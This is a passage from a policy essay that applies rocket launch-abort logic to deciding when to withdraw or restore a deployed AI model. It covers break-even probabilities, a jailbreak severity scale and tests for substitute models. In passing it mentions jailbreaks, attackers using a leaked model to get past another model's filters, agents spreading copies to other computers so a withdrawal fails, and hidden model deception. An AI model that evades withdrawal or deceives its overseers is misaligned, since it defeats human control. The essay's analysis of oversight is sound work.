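Even then, the break-even figure can reduce what people need to agree on. If one expert puts the probability of disaster at 1% and another at 10%, both should favour withdrawal in the example. They would disagree about withdrawal only if their estimates fell on opposite sides of 0.14%. But the break-even figure depends on the size of the disaster. If the disaster might cause anything from 10 to 10,000 serious harms, the figure could be anywhere from 14% to 0.014%, and many reasonable estimates of the probability would fall within that range.

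### The launch-abort rule applied to a model

A rocket's operator sets the limits that trigger an abort before launch. No agreed limit existed for jailbreaks when the US government acted on the Amazon report. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily people could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion.

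The scale could become a trigger if the companies agreed on a score at which they would withdraw a model. As drafted, it measures only the danger of the jailbreak, so an operator who set limits by it would ignore the harm of withdrawing the model. A full shutdown needs stronger evidence when many users depend on the model and have no substitute. O'Brien and colleagues partly account for this harm by proposing a low threshold for mild responses, such as filtering, and a high one for a shutdown.

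At 0.1 serious harms a day, withdrawing the model in the example would exceed the launch rule's cap of 0.01 after 2.4 hours. Keeping it in service would also exceed the cap, since the fault could cause 1,000 harms. When both options exceed the cap, the launch rule requires the operator to change the design before the flight. For a model, this could mean finding a better substitute, or accepting only about 7,100 safety-relevant queries a day instead of a million. The figure of 0.01 has no special authority for AI, but any cap is useful because it forces the developer to consider hospitals' dependence on the model before selling it to them.

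Launch operators must also compare aborting with continuing the flight, and they can simulate both. A developer can likewise simulate both withdrawing a model and keeping it deployed when the problem is the faulty update, but not when it is hidden deception.

A withdrawal can fail, as a destruct system can. Someone may have stolen the model, an agent may have started programs on other computers, or the substitute may have the same fault. Users may also move to a rival's model with the same fault. In another scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, attackers use a leaked model to break through a second model's filters. The developer considers letting approved customers keep their access but decides against it because the attackers could hack into their accounts.

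If a withdrawal averts only a tenth of the harm, the break-even probability in the example rises from 0.14% to 1.4%. If it averts almost nothing, no probability is high enough to justify it. According to Anthropic, this was true of Amazon's technique, because the weaker models that stayed online could do the same work. The order might still have been justified if officials feared that the jailbreak would expose stronger abilities that only Fable 5 had, but Anthropic denies that it exposed any.

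A launch operator's duty to abort ends when aborting would cut the risk of disaster by less than half. Under the same rule, a developer would not have to withdraw a model if copies or rival models would keep the danger almost as great. Developers could easily abuse this. If five companies sell models with the same fault, each can say that withdrawing its own would cut the risk by only a fifth, so none has to act. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want developers and regulators to discuss whether other companies' models should be withdrawn too.

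Unlike a destroyed rocket, a withdrawn model can be restored, so the rule for withdrawing it also needs a test for restoring it. O'Brien and colleagues want an "extremely high bar" for restoring a model that can cause a catastrophe, and they want outsiders to test the model. A bar that ignores the users who depend on a model could keep it offline for too long. In the example, each further day offline causes 0.1 serious harms, so the developer should restore the model once the chance of the 1,000 harms falls below 0.01% a day. Drug trials offer a precedent for dividing the decision between a company and an independent body. When a participant in a COVID-19 vaccine trial fell ill, the company paused the trial and an independent board advised on whether to restart it.

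### Evidence that would settle the disagreements

Most of the points on which the two views differ are open to some kind of test:

| Disagreement | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|
| Whether outsiders can estimate the harm of a withdrawal | Paired tests on stored queries, and rehearsals with real users |
| Whether the substitute has the same fault | The cases that raised the alarm, run on both models by an independent tester |
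| Whether a withdrawal reaches every copy | A timed exercise that includes cloud companies and running agents |
| How often an alarm is real | A public record of alarms and of what investigators later found |
| How much harm going on could do | Injury counts for ordinary faults; for loss of control, no such data exist |

Rehearsals would show things that stored queries can't, such as whether customers' software breaks and whether staff notice bad answers. But they are too small to detect rare errors. If a developer moved 1% of the example's traffic to the substitute for 14 days, the substitute would handle 140,000 queries. Finding no errors would rule out error rates above about one in 47,000, but a full withdrawal at that rate would still cause about 300 serious harms. A rehearsal could therefore supplement the paired tests but not replace them. Planned retirements could supply further evidence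 with little extra effort if developers recorded what went wrong for their customers.

Testing the substitute takes little effort, and Anthropic's work on the Amazon report shows that a developer can do it within weeks. In a future case, an independent tester could run the same kind of test before anyone orders a withdrawal, unless the danger is too urgent to wait, but the test would cover only the fault that somebody has noticed.

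A record of alarms could settle some cases quickly. If investigators judged three of the first 100 alarms to be real, the true share would probably be at least 0.6%, well above the example's break-even probability of 0.14%. Showing that the share is below 0.14% would take over 2,000 alarms, all of them false. It would therefore be easier to use the record to justify withdrawals than to show that they are unnecessary. The record's value also depends on whether investigators can tell a real fault from a false alarm, which for deception may require better interpretability tools than exist now.

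The last disagreement may remain unresolved. Researchers can narrow their estimates of the harm from cyberattacks or faulty medical advice by studying past cases, but there has been no catastrophic loss of control to study. A regulator who wants a criterion for loss of control has to choose a figure for the harm without such evidence, and should publish the figure so that others can see how much the decision depends on it.
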